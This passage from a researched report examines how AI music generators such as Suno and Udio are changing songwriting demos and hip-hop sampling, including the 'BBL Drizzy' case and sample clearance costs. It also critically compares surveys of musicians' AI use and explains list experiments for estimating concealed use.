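This makes the claim that the market is "toast" believable, but The Decoder's account has no sales figures to support it. Generators also aren't the only new competition. *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync*, a 2026 Berklee College of Music report supported by the software company Adobe, draws on a survey of 1,003 people who make videos or music or work in marketing. It reports that social platforms have overtaken traditional music libraries to become respondents' main source of music for videos, and that AI use has grown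 among some of them. A library composer whose royalties fell in 2026 may therefore have lost customers to the songs that come free with a social media app as well as to Suno. Separating the two effects would require the libraries' sales records.

### More writers at the door

The usual defense of AI demos is that they help people who could never afford traditional ones. A lyricist who had kept songs in a notebook for thirty years tells such a story in Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026). This writer would have had no demos without Suno, so the first ones took no work from anybody, and they even created some. According to Interspace Music's *Suno AI Helps Songwriter Turn 30-Year-Old Lyrics into Finished Tracks*, the lyricist then contacted Nashville studios and searched two freelance sites for producers, singers and engineers, and the producer Vito Astone recreated all the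 instrumental parts of one song. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, who already has a career, also uses Suno for demos and then finishes the songs with his producers.

WYSU reported that a therapist in Virginia generated a theme song for her podcast, then asked Eriq Troi, a musician in Akron, to remake it with live instruments because users don't own the songs they make on Suno's free plan. Generators can bring musicians customers they would never have had, but stories like this aren't evidence that the new customers make up for the lost ones. Subscribers who own the output also have less reason to hire a musician.

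Cheap demos may also do little to improve a newcomer's chances of selling a song. At the pitch meeting described in RealClearBooks, about a hundred songwriters queued for fifty places. The publisher's representative listened to ninety seconds of each song and asked for copies of perhaps six. Better demos don't increase the number of songs chosen. A writer with the only polished recording in the room has an advantage, but it disappears when half the room has one, and the people who used to make those recordings still lose their fees. The RealClearBooks songwriter heard several tracks at the meeting that were, in effect, great recordings of bad songs. A publisher can no longer take an expensive sound as a sign that somebody believed in the song enough to spend $500 on it.

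Many young players learn to work quickly in a studio on demo sessions. Harding warns that if this "farm team" disappears, the industry may later run short of experienced musicians. Nobody can test this yet, because most people who would have started on demos in 2025 would still be beginners.

Publishers disagree about AI demos. Eric Olson, a music publisher, told Harding that he encourages his writers to use Suno. McFarland finds the publishers he pitches to "incredibly wary" of anything that might involve AI, because they can't tell who created what. SongU, an online songwriting school, reports that some professionals accept AI demos if the writer discloses them, while others reject them outright, partly for the sake of demo singers and musicians. McFarland says some publishers now want to go back to work tapes, with one voice and one instrument, so they know a person wrote the song. McFarland,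 who spent years as an engineer removing imperfections from recordings, expects musicians to start leaving them in.

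## How AI-generated retro samples replace old records in hip-hop

An AI-generated retro sample is new audio that imitates an old soul, funk or jazz record, and producers cut it up as they would a sample from vinyl. According to The Decoder, hip-hop producers use these samples instead of licensing soul records from the 1960s and 1970s or hiring studio musicians. The generated sample stays in the released song, whereas an AI demo is usually replaced when the artist re-records it.

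Musicians were reusing parts of records before the practice was called sampling. Rancic's *What Does Sampling Mean in An Era of Instant Music Generation?* traces hip-hop sampling to Jamaican sound system operators, who picked out the passages of a record that could hold a crowd and reworked them in performance. The inventors of the Fairlight CMI, a 1979 synthesizer that could record a sound and replay it at different pitches, coined the term. Later machines such as the E-mu SP-1200 let producers slice up a few seconds of a soul record and play the pieces in a new order. The French producer Alan Braxe, who still has an SP-1200, told The Ringer that using it feels like splitting wood by hand.

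### Why clearance is slow and costly

To clear a sample, a producer needs permission from the owners of both the recording and the composition. Each usually asks for an advance, paid up front, and a share of the new song. The law doesn't set a price or a deadline, and either owner can block the sample by refusing.

Many songs that producers want to sample contain samples themselves, so clearing one sample can mean clearing several more. The Houston rapper Monaleo's "Beating Down Yo Block" uses a song by Yungstar, who readily agreed. But Yungstar had sampled Kris Kross, whose record belongs to Sony. Kris Kross had sampled the Notorious B.I.G., who had sampled Isaac Hayes's version of "Walk On By". The Ringer reports that Monaleo therefore shares her songwriting credits with Burt Bacharach, who co-wrote "Walk On By" in the 1960s. Toby Oniyitan, the label head who commissioned Monaleo's beat,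 calls clearance "always a nasty fight". Delays in clearance do more harm than they used to, because a preview can become popular online months before the song is cleared for release.

In the 1980s, some producers cleared their samples, but many risked using them without permission. Labels already knew this was dangerous, but two lawsuits in 1991 made it much riskier and showed them what it might cost. The Turtles, a 1960s band, sued De La Soul and reached a settlement. Gilbert O'Sullivan sued Biz Markie over "Alone Again (Naturally)", and Veeps' *The Hook Brings Us Back* credits the court's ruling with making clearance mandatory.

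Owners also raised their demands when they realized how much money hip-hop was making. Sting ended up with most of the publishing, the songwriters' side of a song's income, on Diddy's "I'll Be Missing You" and Juice WRLD's "Lucid Dreams". When a track used several samples, so many owners shared that income that little remained for the people who made the track. Thes One, of the rap duo People Under the Stairs, describes the result as a class system in which Diddy could clear almost anything and smaller acts had to make records without samples. His group tried to clear the samples on a 2002 album and succeeded with only one, from a record owned by the Brunswick bowling ball company.

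### Replays, loops and disguises

Producers can pay less by having the part replayed. Musicians re-record the few bars the producer wants, and the producer samples the new version. The owner of the old recording then has no claim, because nobody has copied it. The owner of the composition can still refuse or ask for a share.

Using a new loop written to sound old avoids the need for permission from the owners of an old recording and its composition. Loop producers compose and record a few bars of imitation soul and offer them to other producers. In a 2024 Billboard article that Radio X reposted, the music lawyer Uwonda Carter says that such a loop can cost 5 to 10 percent or more from the producer's side of the publishing. A generated sample serves the same purpose for less money, and Carter thinks loop producers "have the most to be concerned about".

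Other producers disguise their samples instead of clearing them. Todd Edwards, a dance producer, chopped old records into fragments of a few notes, partly to protect himself from labels' lawyers. Disguising samples has become harder. Edwards co-produced "Face to Face", a 2001 Daft Punk track, and in 2023 hobbyists found what they believe is its last unidentified sample. Google software that can recognize a second or two of music had helped them find others. When an article about these hobbyists appeared, seven producers texted it to Thes One, who noticed "a little bit of panic". A generated sample is cheaper than clearing a real one, and it is safer than using one without clearance because there is no original for anyone to find.

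### From prompt to beat

The producer starts by describing an imaginary record, which might be a slow Southern soul ballad from 1971 with a female singer, an organ, horns and no drums. Leaving out the drums is useful because they often spoil a sample. Edwards says he had to give up many good passages because of a loud snare in the middle. Asking for Isaac Hayes by name would probably help less than one might expect. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, says the company chose not to use artist names as a category of training data, according to TheWrap, so the prompt has to describe the sound instead. Veeps reports that producers also add obscure descriptions and technical instructions to avoid signs of AI.

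The producer then generates many versions and listens for a few good bars. This replaces digging, the hours producers spend searching record shops or YouTube for something to sample. Suno's Pro plan offers up to 500 songs a month with commercial rights, Rancic reports. KCRW's *Suno AI can produce pro songs. What's it mean for musicians?* put the price of Suno at about $10 a month in 2024, which would make each song cost about two cents. But the songs may not differ much. Rancic quotes one user who got almost the same song from Suno with very different prompts, and another who got the exact same song from Udio twice, days apart. A producer who samples a generated song can't be sure that nobody else has a very similar one.

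Next, the producer separates the chosen bars into stems and might keep the organ and the voice but replace the bass. Then comes chopping, in which the producer cuts the audio into single chords, notes or syllables and rearranges them. Finally, the producer may change the pitch by changing the playback speed. A semitone is the distance between neighboring piano keys, and to raise a sample by $n$ semitones, the sampler plays it faster by a factor of

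$$r = 2^{n/12}$$

Raising a sample's pitch by three semitones by speeding it up makes it 1.19 times as fast. A ballad at 80 beats a minute becomes a loop at 95, and the singer's voice becomes high and squeaky, as in Kanye West's early productions. Current software can change pitch and speed separately, but many producers like the sound of changing them together.

Retro samples are also easy to generate in one respect, because listeners expect an old soul record to sound dull and a little damaged. The loss of high frequencies that might ruin a modern pop vocal is therefore less of a problem.

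| Source of the sample | What it costs | Whose permission the producer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared old record | Advances and a share of the new song | The owners of the recording and the composition |
| Replay | Musicians, studio time and usually a share of the new song | The owner of the composition |
| Bought loop | Often 5 to 10 percent or more from the producer's side of the publishing | The loop producer |
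| Generated sample | A subscription, about $10 a month in 2024 | The AI company, under its terms of use; the rights in the result are uncertain |

Suppose again that a song earns $60,000 in composition royalties. By custom, half goes to the producer and half to whoever wrote the lyrics. A producer who uses a generated sample keeps the full $30,000. If a loop producer takes 10 percent of the producer's side, $27,000 is left. If the owners of an old song demand half of the composition and the new writers split the rest equally, the producer gets $15,000, and somebody must also pay the advances.

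A famous sample may be worth that price. If it doubles what the new song earns, the producer is back to earning $30,000, and the artist also gets more concerts and endorsements. Oniyitan would rather have "a small percentage of something" than all of nothing. In the article on Radio X, the publishing executive Evan Bogart doubts that AI could ever replace a nostalgic sample, such as Latto's use of Mariah Carey's "Fantasy", because listeners bring their memories of the old song to the new one. But he can imagine AI replacing the obscure records that producers chop up until nobody recognizes them.

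Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who clears samples for Drake and Kendrick Lamar, disputes that generated samples are cheap. In 2023 The Ringer asked her about a beat that seems to sample an Earth, Wind & Fire song that never existed. She said the producer would have to license every Earth, Wind & Fire song the AI had used to imitate the band. That would make the generated sample by far the most expensive of the four. However, she has a business interest in clearance, and the first famous deal over an AI-generated sample didn't follow her rule.

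### "BBL Drizzy"

In April 2024, during Drake's feud with Kendrick Lamar, the comedian Willonius Hatcher wrote a joke song about Drake's rumored cosmetic surgery. Hatcher put the lyrics into Udio and tried country, Afrobeats and yacht rock before choosing vintage soul. *AI-generated 'BBL Drizzy' started as a Drake joke* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that Hatcher is not a musician. Without AI, he would have needed a 1970s singer, a band and a studio, and he said the song "just wouldn't have happened".

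On 5 May the producer Metro Boomin, whom Drake had insulted, released a beat that sampled "BBL Drizzy" and offered $10,000 for the best rap over it. People played the beat more than three million times on SoundCloud within a week. Metro Boomin didn't know that the soul song he sampled was AI-generated. One of the most successful producers in hip-hop made this mistake with a generator from early 2024, so other producers have probably made it since. Some producers who don't disclose AI-generated samples today may not know they are using them.

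Metro Boomin never put his version on streaming services. Carter, who is also his lawyer, recalled that his label wanted the sample cleared first, but nobody knew what clearance would involve for an AI song. On 24 May, Drake rapped over the sample anyway on Sexyy Red's "U My Everything", which, according to the article on Radio X, was the first official release with an AI-generated sample.

Hatcher's lawyer, Donald Woodard, who is Carter's partner, treated the lyrics and the recording separately. Hatcher had written the lyrics, so Drake and Sexyy Red needed his permission and had to pay him. Udio had generated the recording, which Woodard considered public domain, and so free for anyone to use, based on US Copyright Office guidance. Four days after the song came out, the two sides agreed on an advance and a share of the publishing, and kept the amounts confidential.

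The deal reflects lawyers' reading of the guidance, which no court has tested. For most producers, a deal would be even simpler, because an instrumental loop has no lyricist to pay. Woodard expected AI samples to be "cleaner and cheaper", but a man in Australia claimed that he had made "BBL Drizzy" 12 years earlier. Spotify took down Hatcher's original, although Udio's records show that Hatcher made it with Udio.

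Drake's "U My Everything" isn't an example of hidden use, because the sample's origin was public knowledge and part of the joke by the time he used it. "Rubberz", a summer 2026 hit by Fenix Flexin of the rap group Shoreline Mafia, comes much closer. *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music* (Johri and Rivera, 2026) calls it one of the biggest songs in the country that summer and reports that he at first indicated it wasn't AI, then admitted to using AI. The Rolling Stone testimony lacks this kind of first-hand admission. But the admission doesn't establish that he used a retro sample, so it supports the general claim about hidden use better than it supports Young Guru's estimate.

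### Is it more than half?

Young Guru's "more than half" applies only to sample-based hip-hop. Much rap has no samples, and trap in particular relies mostly on synthesizers and drum machines. Guru gives no count, and it is unclear which sample-based music he includes. He could mean the sessions that he and his colleagues work on, everything that major labels release, or every beat for sale online, and the share might be very different in each.

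Guru has no obvious reason to promote the technology. In 2023 Timbaland, another famous producer, announced a program that would let young rappers use the voices of dead stars. Guru called the idea dangerous and "corny" and said he sided with the Luddites. Bras Nevares's *Jay-Z A.I. Verse Scares Hip-Hop World* describes Guru's warning about an AI-generated verse in the voice of Jay-Z, his longtime employer. Two years later, he pleaded with Timbaland on Instagram over a new AI venture, according to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025).

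These objections were mainly to cloned voices and imitation artists, so they don't conflict with what he told Rolling Stone about samples. In a 2023 Okayplayer interview, *Young Guru, Hip-Hop's Tech-Forward Innovator, Shares His Concerns with AI*, he predicted that some kid would make beats by asking software for a certain bassline and "trap-style drums", and that listeners wouldn't care how the song was made. He said then that he hadn't listened to much AI-made music, but by 2026 he evidently thought his prediction had come true. His account has one advantage over that of Suno's chief executive, because a critic of AI gains nothing from making its use look normal. But his alarm may also lead him to overestimate how far its use has spread.

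Insiders' impressions of AI use depend heavily on whom they work with. Ari's Take quotes Harvey Mason Jr., the head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, as saying that every producer and songwriter he has worked with uses AI. The site counters that many Grammy winners of every genre don't use it. Both claims could be accurate for the people each source knows. Mason may also be including AI tools other than music generators.

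The closest thing to a count is a survey by Rap Fame, an app for recording and sharing rap songs, and it appears to contradict Guru. Rap Fame surveyed about 1,500 of its users in early spring 2026 for *The Rap Report* (2026). Of these underground artists, 75.2 percent said they don't use AI to make music, 18.8 percent said they use it sometimes, about 2 percent said they use it regularly, and 4.6 percent weren't sure.

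Guru's estimate could still be right, because few of these artists may make sample-based music. Only 8.6 percent make boom bap, the style most closely associated with chopped soul and jazz records, compared with 25.4 percent for trap and 20 percent for drill. If boom bap were the only sample-based style, half of its makers would amount to 4.3 percent of the respondents, far fewer than the roughly 21 percent who use AI at least sometimes. The real share of sample users must be higher, since some drill producers, such as Cash Cobain in New York, sample constantly. If $s$ is the share of respondents who work with samples, half of them could be AI users as long as

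$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s \le 0.208, \quad \text{so} \quad s \le 0.416$$

The survey would therefore rule out AI use by most of Rap Fame's sample-based artists only if more than about 42 percent of all respondents worked with samples. Rap Fame doesn't report that share.

Many rappers also record over beats that somebody else made, so a rapper can truthfully report using no AI and still be rapping over a generated sample without knowing it. Guru was also talking about music, while Rap Fame counted people. If one producer in five uses a generator and makes five times as many beats as each of the others, that producer makes 56 percent of the beats.

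Rap Fame's figures can't represent the professionals Guru works with, because the company describes its users as more than casual hobbyists but unlikely to earn their whole living from music. These users also belong to a community that prizes authenticity, which makes AI use embarrassing to admit even in a survey. Rap Fame shares that attitude and presents the results under the heading "Don't Believe the AI Hype".

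Researchers could settle the matter by starting with a fixed list of songs, such as every entry on Billboard's hip-hop chart in one year, plus a random selection of smaller releases. They would pick out the songs with a sample, or something that sounds like one, and find out whether each sound came from an old record, a replay, a human-made loop or a generator. This would require producers' project files, presumably in exchange for anonymity, because credits list the writers of a cleared sample but needn't mention a generator. The business records of clearance agents and loop sellers would be easier to check. If generators had taken over half of this music in about two years, these businesses should have lost many customers, but The Decoder's article mentions no such figures.

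Guru's remark is decent evidence that an experienced engineer now comes across generated samples all the time, but it is too weak to support any particular percentage.

### What disappears with the old records

When a generated sample replaces a cleared one, the owners of the old song lose an advance and a share of the new song. It is unclear how much of that money would have reached the original musicians, since some of it goes to companies that acquired the rights, such as the bowling ball manufacturer that People Under the Stairs dealt with. The Ringer also describes reissue labels that found the artists behind obscure samples, bought their publishing rights for a small amount of cash and then threatened to sue the producers who had sampled them. Rights owners lose no fee when a small act that could never have afforded clearance generates a sample, but a loop producer may.

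Living producers probably have more to lose than the owners of old records. Martin Clancy, who chairs an AI ethics committee at the engineering association IEEE, told Roytburg that famous producers would survive because artists want a famous name on a song, but that AI might eliminate "bedroom producers" who sell beats in bulk. The entertainment lawyer Jason Boyarski was less worried, at least in the short run, because a producer also has to get the vocals right and rework the parts.

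A generated sample also has no link to a real record. Rancic calls a sample a trace of a recording, a room, a voice and a past moment, and these survive even when the listener doesn't recognize the source. Parker Thiessen, an Edmonton musician who searches thrift stores and dollar bins for records, feels a kinship with any producer who has found the same obscure song. He compares AI music to hearing about somebody else's dream. Travis John, who makes experimental hip-hop in Toronto, finds it "disgusting" that a website subscription could replace the search for old records. Scientific American notes that DJs sample songs they love, and that AI companies also train their models on music people love, but listeners can't easily feel that connection.

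This argument is strongest for producers who enjoy the search and for listeners who share their knowledge. It matters less to someone who hears two seconds of chopped organ on the radio and doesn't wonder where it came from. Still, a cleared sample can lead curious listeners back to the old record, which a generated sample can't do.

The most serious charge is that AI exploits Black artists. In June 2026 The Atlantic published a tool for searching more than 21 million tracks in AI training data. Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used to train* (2026) reports that the R&B singer SZA found 238 of her songs there. SZA wrote that Black people are 13 percent of the American population yet influence the world with their sound, and that they are "the easiest to steal from". She also accused the producer Diplo of owning part of Suno and trying to train it on Black writers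 and producers. Happy Mag's *SZA slams AI musicians, calls out Diplo* (2026) reports that his representatives haven't confirmed the stake.

A match in The Atlantic's tool doesn't prove that a particular company used the song. But Suno has said that it trained on essentially all the music files of reasonable quality it could download, and Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped "millions of songs" from YouTube and Deezer* reports a leak that revealed over two million clips in its training data. SZA's charge fits retro samples very well, though her remark that she had yet to hear a "white AI song" is an exaggeration, given how many country demos are made with Suno. Black musicians created most of the soul and funk that producers want to imitate, and many signed contracts in the 1960s that paid them badly. Producers can now get their sound without paying even sample clearance fees. Many of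 the producers who benefit are also Black, which complicates the charge but doesn't help the older musicians.

The same complaint arose over FN Meka, an AI rapper whom a major label signed and then dropped. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Major Record Label Drops Robot Rapper After Signing Sparks Backlash* quotes the activist group Industry Blackout, which pointed out that Gunna, a real Black rapper featured on one of FN Meka's songs, was in jail over the same type of lyrics. An artificial rapper would never face charges. Applied to samples, the argument would be that producers get the style of Black musicians without anyone living the lives the music came from.

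Suno's policy on artist names doesn't really address this, because it protects individual stars and not the style of a whole community. Licensing could do more. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno's newest models train on licensed music from Warner. Warner owns Atlantic Records, where Aretha Franklin made many of her best-known recordings. Whether any of the licensing money reaches the musicians on such records depends on their contracts.

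Producers who defend AI usually compare it to earlier machines. Dr. Dre says its opponents sound like people who would have opposed the drum machine, and that he uses it "to see what it would do with what I just did". Tyga, who made guitar solos and 1980s synthesizer sounds with AI for his album *$tarface*, compares it to Auto-Tune and says the writing and vocals are all his own. Johri and Rivera include both among the few rappers who openly embrace the technology. Diplo has suggested that purists who won't adapt should drive for Uber. But the producer Kenny Beats accuses Suno's employees of "stealing from countless struggling musicians".

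The comparison with drum machines addresses the complaint that AI is too easy, but not the complaint about training data, since nobody had to copy millions of records to build a drum machine. Sampling is a closer precedent. When Ice Cube called AI "demonic" in 2023, Bove (2023) pointed out in *Ice Cube, musician who became famous rapping over samples* that the rapper had built his own career on other people's recordings. Othello Beats, a producer who has worked with Pop Smoke and Meek Mill, told Roytburg that AI differs from sampling in scale, because a computer can scan almost every song in the world.

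Young Guru also remembers when critics said that hip-hop producers weren't musicians and were just ripping off other people's music. He told Okayplayer that the owners of the old records eventually found out and demanded payment, and the two sides worked out legal terms. He wanted a similar system for voices.

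## How many professionals use music generators

Rap Fame's survey covered underground rappers, so it is weak evidence about Nashville writers or pop producers. Technology companies and royalty societies have surveyed musicians across all genres. Their headline figures for AI use range from about a third to 87 percent, but most of those figures don't measure the use of music generators.

### What the surveys asked

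The survey whose respondents most closely resemble the professionals in the Rolling Stone report appeared in February 2026. Sonarworks, an audio software company, commissioned it from the recording magazine Sound On Sound. Inglis reports in *AI & Music Tech In 2026* that over 70 percent of respondents were working professionals with more than a decade of experience. About one in five respondents used AI regularly, around half used it occasionally or experimentally, and fewer than one in five had no interest in it.

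The Decoder adds the first two groups together and puts the total, "seven out of ten", beside Rolling Stone's claims about generators, so readers could easily take it as confirmation. But Sonarworks reported that the most popular tools were for audio restoration, used by 58 percent, followed by mixing assistants at 38 percent. Only 20.9 percent used composition tools. Songwriters made up 13.7 percent of the sample, or about 160 people.

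Three other companies that sell to musicians ran surveys in late 2025. LANDR, which masters and distributes music, published *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). Tracklib, which sells pre-cleared samples, published *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025). The third survey, by Moises and Water & Music, also measured savings on studio time.

Royalty societies have surveyed their own members. The consultancy Goldmedia (2024) ran a survey for APRA AMCOS, the society for Australia and New Zealand. The Finnish society Teosto published *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025), and the Spanish society SGAE published *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025).

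| Survey | Who answered | When | AI of any kind | Nearest figure for generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonarworks | 1,194 music creators, mostly experienced professionals | Published February 2026 | About 20% use it regularly, about half occasionally | 20.9% use composition tools |
| LANDR | 1,241 people from LANDR's own community | 30 September to 6 October 2025 | 87% use it somewhere in their workflow | 29% use song generators at some stage |
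| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them recruited through Moises | November and December 2025 | 67% used it for music-related work in the past year | 24% of AI users, or 16% of everyone, generated full songs from text |
| Tracklib | 1,734 producers worldwide | Published November 2025 | 32% currently use it in music production | 6% use fully generative tools |
| Goldmedia | 4,274 APRA AMCOS members | 31 May to 20 June 2024 | 38% have used it in their work | No separate figure; 14% used AI in creative work |
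| Teosto | 1,108 people, reached by email to all members and through partners and social media | December 2024 and January 2025 | 47% have used it for something related to music | 6% used it to create a complete song |
| SGAE | 1,257 members, invited by email | 3 December 2024 to 3 January 2025 | 34% have used it | 42% of AI users, or 14% of everyone, have used Suno |

### Why the totals differ so much

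Much of the spread comes from differences in what counts as using AI. This is clearest in Teosto's Finnish survey because the same people answered every question. Of its respondents, 47 percent had used AI for some musical purpose, which could be a cover image or marketing text, 35 percent had used it to make music, including lyrics and mixing, and 6 percent had used it to create a complete song.

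LANDR asked about 52 ways AI can help an artist, including cover art and research on target audiences. A musician who had used only one of them would count toward the 87 percent. Tracklib asked producers whether they currently use AI in music production, and 32 percent said yes. The two companies published their results a day apart.

Their customers also differ. LANDR says it launched the first AI mastering tool, so anyone who uses its main product already uses AI. Moises is known for stem separation, and 71 percent of the AI users in its survey had separated stems. Tracklib's customers pay for recordings by human musicians, and the company benefits if producers distrust generated ones. Each company's results are what one would expect from its customers, though this doesn't mean that anybody falsified them.

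The royalty societies don't sell AI tools, but they campaign for AI companies to pay their members. Their surveys also depend on who chooses to reply. According to APRA AMCOS's *AI and Music* (2024), the society represents more than 119,000 people, so fewer than 4 percent of them took part. SGAE gives a margin of error of 2.82 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not the possibility that people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer an emailed survey about it.

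A survey's wording can affect its results as much as its sampling. More than three quarters of Teosto's respondents said AI had already reduced their income, whereas most of the earners in the Moises survey had seen no change. Teosto's chart shows only four answers, which all describe a rise or a fall and add up to 100 percent, so musicians whose income hadn't changed apparently had no matching answer to choose.

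Some sources repeat the figures incorrectly. APRA AMCOS states in its summary that 33 percent of music creators use AI regularly. In Goldmedia's full report, 33 percent is the share of AI *users* who use it quite often or nearly always, or about one in eight of all respondents. *Dream machine* (2026), a preprint on AI in the creative industries, attributes the finding that 87 percent of producers use AI to a survey of over 1,100 professionals, then lists Sonarworks' results for restoration, mixing and mastering. But the 87 percent matches LANDR's survey of its own community, which included beginners.

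Some of the difference comes from when the surveys were done. The largest, by the German and French societies GEMA and SACEM, is also one of the oldest. It surveyed 15,073 people in autumn 2023, and about a third had used AI. Goldmedia cites an earlier Teosto survey in which 21 percent of 717 artists had used AI to create music, compared with 35 percent by January 2025. The two samples may differ, but a rise of this size in less than two years is plausible.

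### Generators alone

As shares of all respondents, the figures in the last column of the table run from 6 to 29 percent, much lower than readers would expect from the headlines. They don't all measure the same thing, and none exactly matches what the Nashville writers do. A writer who uploads a phone recording to Suno and gets back a full arrangement hasn't created a song "from text prompt", in the words of the Moises questionnaire, but might tick "accompaniment / backing track generation", which 40 percent of the AI users did. Together, the two groups would make up 27 percent of the whole sample if everyone who generated full songs also generated backing tracks, and 43 percent if nobody ticked both boxes. But the backing track option also covers people who made a track to practise guitar over.

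*Musicians on AI Tools in Music* (2026), a survey by Muse Group, which owns the audio editor Audacity, has the same problem. Almost 40 percent listed sound generation among their main uses of AI, which could mean making a song with Suno or just a single synthesizer noise.

SGAE avoided this ambiguity by asking about products by name. Of the 428 members who had used AI, 42 percent had tried Suno, second only to ChatGPT, and 6 percent had tried Udio. Among the 99 who often used AI in composition, 64 percent had used Suno. Members answered in the winter of 2024–25, well before Suno Studio was released, so the share who have used Suno has probably grown.

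SGAE also came closest to asking about releases. It asked members to choose the statement that best described their relationship with AI. About 5 percent said they had made and released several creative works using AI, and another 2 percent said they had developed a project with AI-based creation and production throughout. Another 27 percent had only experimented with AI in isolated projects. The statements cover all kinds of AI, so even the 5 percent may include members who used it only to master their songs.

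It is unclear whether professionals use generators more than amateurs. The Moises survey found that 78 percent of professionals had used AI of some kind, compared with 60 percent of hobbyists. LANDR found the opposite for song generators. *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* (Rowland, 2025) reports that 51 percent of beginners use them, compared with one in four professionals. Both results make sense if professionals like tools that save tedious work and beginners like tools that supply skills they lack. LANDR's one in four is probably the best single figure for professionals' use of generators in late 2025, though it describes the customers of an AI company.

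### The people Shulman meets

Suno's chief executive, Shulman, suggests a far higher share. He told the Hollywood Reporter, "I don't meet a lot of producers and songwriters who aren't using Suno", according to Black Enterprise's *Suno CEO Reveals How ‘Comfortable’ The Music Industry Is Becoming*. He added "at least a little bit", so his claim includes people who have used Suno only a few times.

The remark may be accurate about the people Shulman meets. Suno held a songwriting camp in Hollywood during Grammy Week, the run of industry events before the awards. The producer Om'Mas Keith led the writers, who generated tracks with Suno and added live instruments. Musicians who object to Suno were unlikely to attend. Someone who meets Shulman, Suno's chief executive, at such an event also has a reason to mention using the product.

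This kind of selection can turn a small minority into a large majority. Let $u$ be the share of professionals who use Suno, and suppose that a user is $k$ times as likely to meet Shulman as a non-user. The share of users among the people he meets is then

$$\frac{uk}{uk + (1-u)}$$

If one professional in five used Suno and users were ten times as likely as non-users to meet him, 71 percent of the professionals he met would be users. If they were twenty times as likely, the share would be 83 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that his remark is compatible with the lower survey figures.

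Autumn Rowe, who has written with Dua Lipa and Jon Batiste, has less reason to exaggerate. Rowe worries about what Suno will do to younger writers, but has seen other songwriters use it for demos that later reached artists, and has begun trying it on old, unreleased songs. Rowe is another named professional who describes Suno being used for demos, but this account doesn't show what percentage of professionals use it.

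### Counting people who would rather not say

All these surveys asked musicians directly, and people under-report behavior that others disapprove of. Water & Music (2025) promised respondents to the Moises survey complete anonymity, which helps, but University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* explains that people often give less than truthful answers even when they are anonymous. Musicians also seem unsure how open to be. Only 6 percent of Sonarworks' respondents said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI, while Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results* reports that more than half of the 1,141 musicians in an earlier survey would.

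A list experiment gets around this by making it impossible to tell what any one person has admitted. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and give each group a list of statements. The lists are identical except that one includes an additional, sensitive statement. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones.

Imagine a survey of 3,000 professional songwriters (all the numbers in this example are invented). The first 1,000 get four harmless statements:

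- I played a live show last month.
- I own a piano.
- I changed publishers in the past year.
- I have written a song in a language other than English.

Their answers average 1.60. The second 1,000 get the same four statements and a fifth: "In the past year, I worked on a released song that contains audio from a music generator." Their answers average 1.90. Because chance alone decided who got which list, the harmless statements should be true of about 1.60 per person in both groups, and the sensitive one accounts for the rest:

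$$\hat{p} = 1.90 - 1.60 = 0.30$$

An estimated 30 percent have therefore worked on such a song. The researchers ask the remaining 1,000 songwriters directly, and 120 of them, or 12 percent, say yes. The difference of 18 percentage points is an estimate of the share who conceal it.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models, gives two assumptions behind the subtraction: the additional statement does not change how people answer the others, and people report their totals truthfully. Someone for whom all five statements are true may misreport the total, because an answer of five would reveal the secret. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

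The price of secrecy is precision. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{1000} + \frac{0.9^2}{1000}} \approx 0.04$$

This gives a 95 percent range of roughly 22 to 38 percent. The direct question gives a narrower range, about 10 to 14 percent, but it is centered on a wrong number.

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on musicians' use of generators, so the size of the undercount is unknown. Results from other groups vary widely. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* describes a list experiment on undergraduates in which almost three times as many had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,500 participants in paid online studies whether they had ever used AI to help with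 one. When asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes. The list experiment gave 14.2 percent, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Sehgal and colleagues also collected chat histories, which are better evidence than survey answers. A separate group of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their histories, and the researchers matched these to the studies the workers had completed. They found that 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT on at least one study. This group isn't typical, but about 63 percent of the surveyed workers also said they used ChatGPT weekly. If those people behaved like the donors, at least 43 percent of all the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, three times the list experiment's estimate. Some surveyed workers may have forgotten a single occasion, and the donors had many chances to use ChatGPT because they had completed about 1,750 studies each.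 But a list experiment may also miss a good deal of AI use.

The workers had made 712,930 submissions, each consisting of one person's answers to one study. AI had helped with only 1 percent of these, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of those cases. If musicians use AI in a similar pattern, most professionals could have used a generator at some point while very few released songs contain generated audio. Asking professionals whether they have ever used a generator can't show whether generated audio is in very few songs or nearly all of them.

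Another indirect method is to ask people about their peers. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and that of other students. KQED reports a gap of 30 percentage points between the two and points out that the students may have hidden their own use or overestimated everyone else's. The same doubt applies to Young Guru's "more than half", to Harvey Mason Jr.'s remark about everyone he works with, and to most of what insiders told Rolling Stone, because they were all describing their peers.

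### Hitmakers

No published survey properly samples the people who write and produce hits. The Moises survey counts anyone who earns some income from music and doesn't identify as a hobbyist as a professional, which would include a guitarist who plays weddings. Only about 12 percent of SGAE's respondents had ever earned more than 7,000 euros in royalties in a year. Sonarworks' respondents have long experience, but that doesn't show that they have worked on hits.

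Hitmakers could use generators more or less than these people do. They get urgent requests from stars, as Lauren Christy did, and a generator is most useful to someone who has only an hour to reply. But they can also afford good musicians and have more to lose from a scandal.

They also write in larger groups, which makes generators more common per song than per person. If each of $n$ writers and producers independently uses a generator on a given song with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

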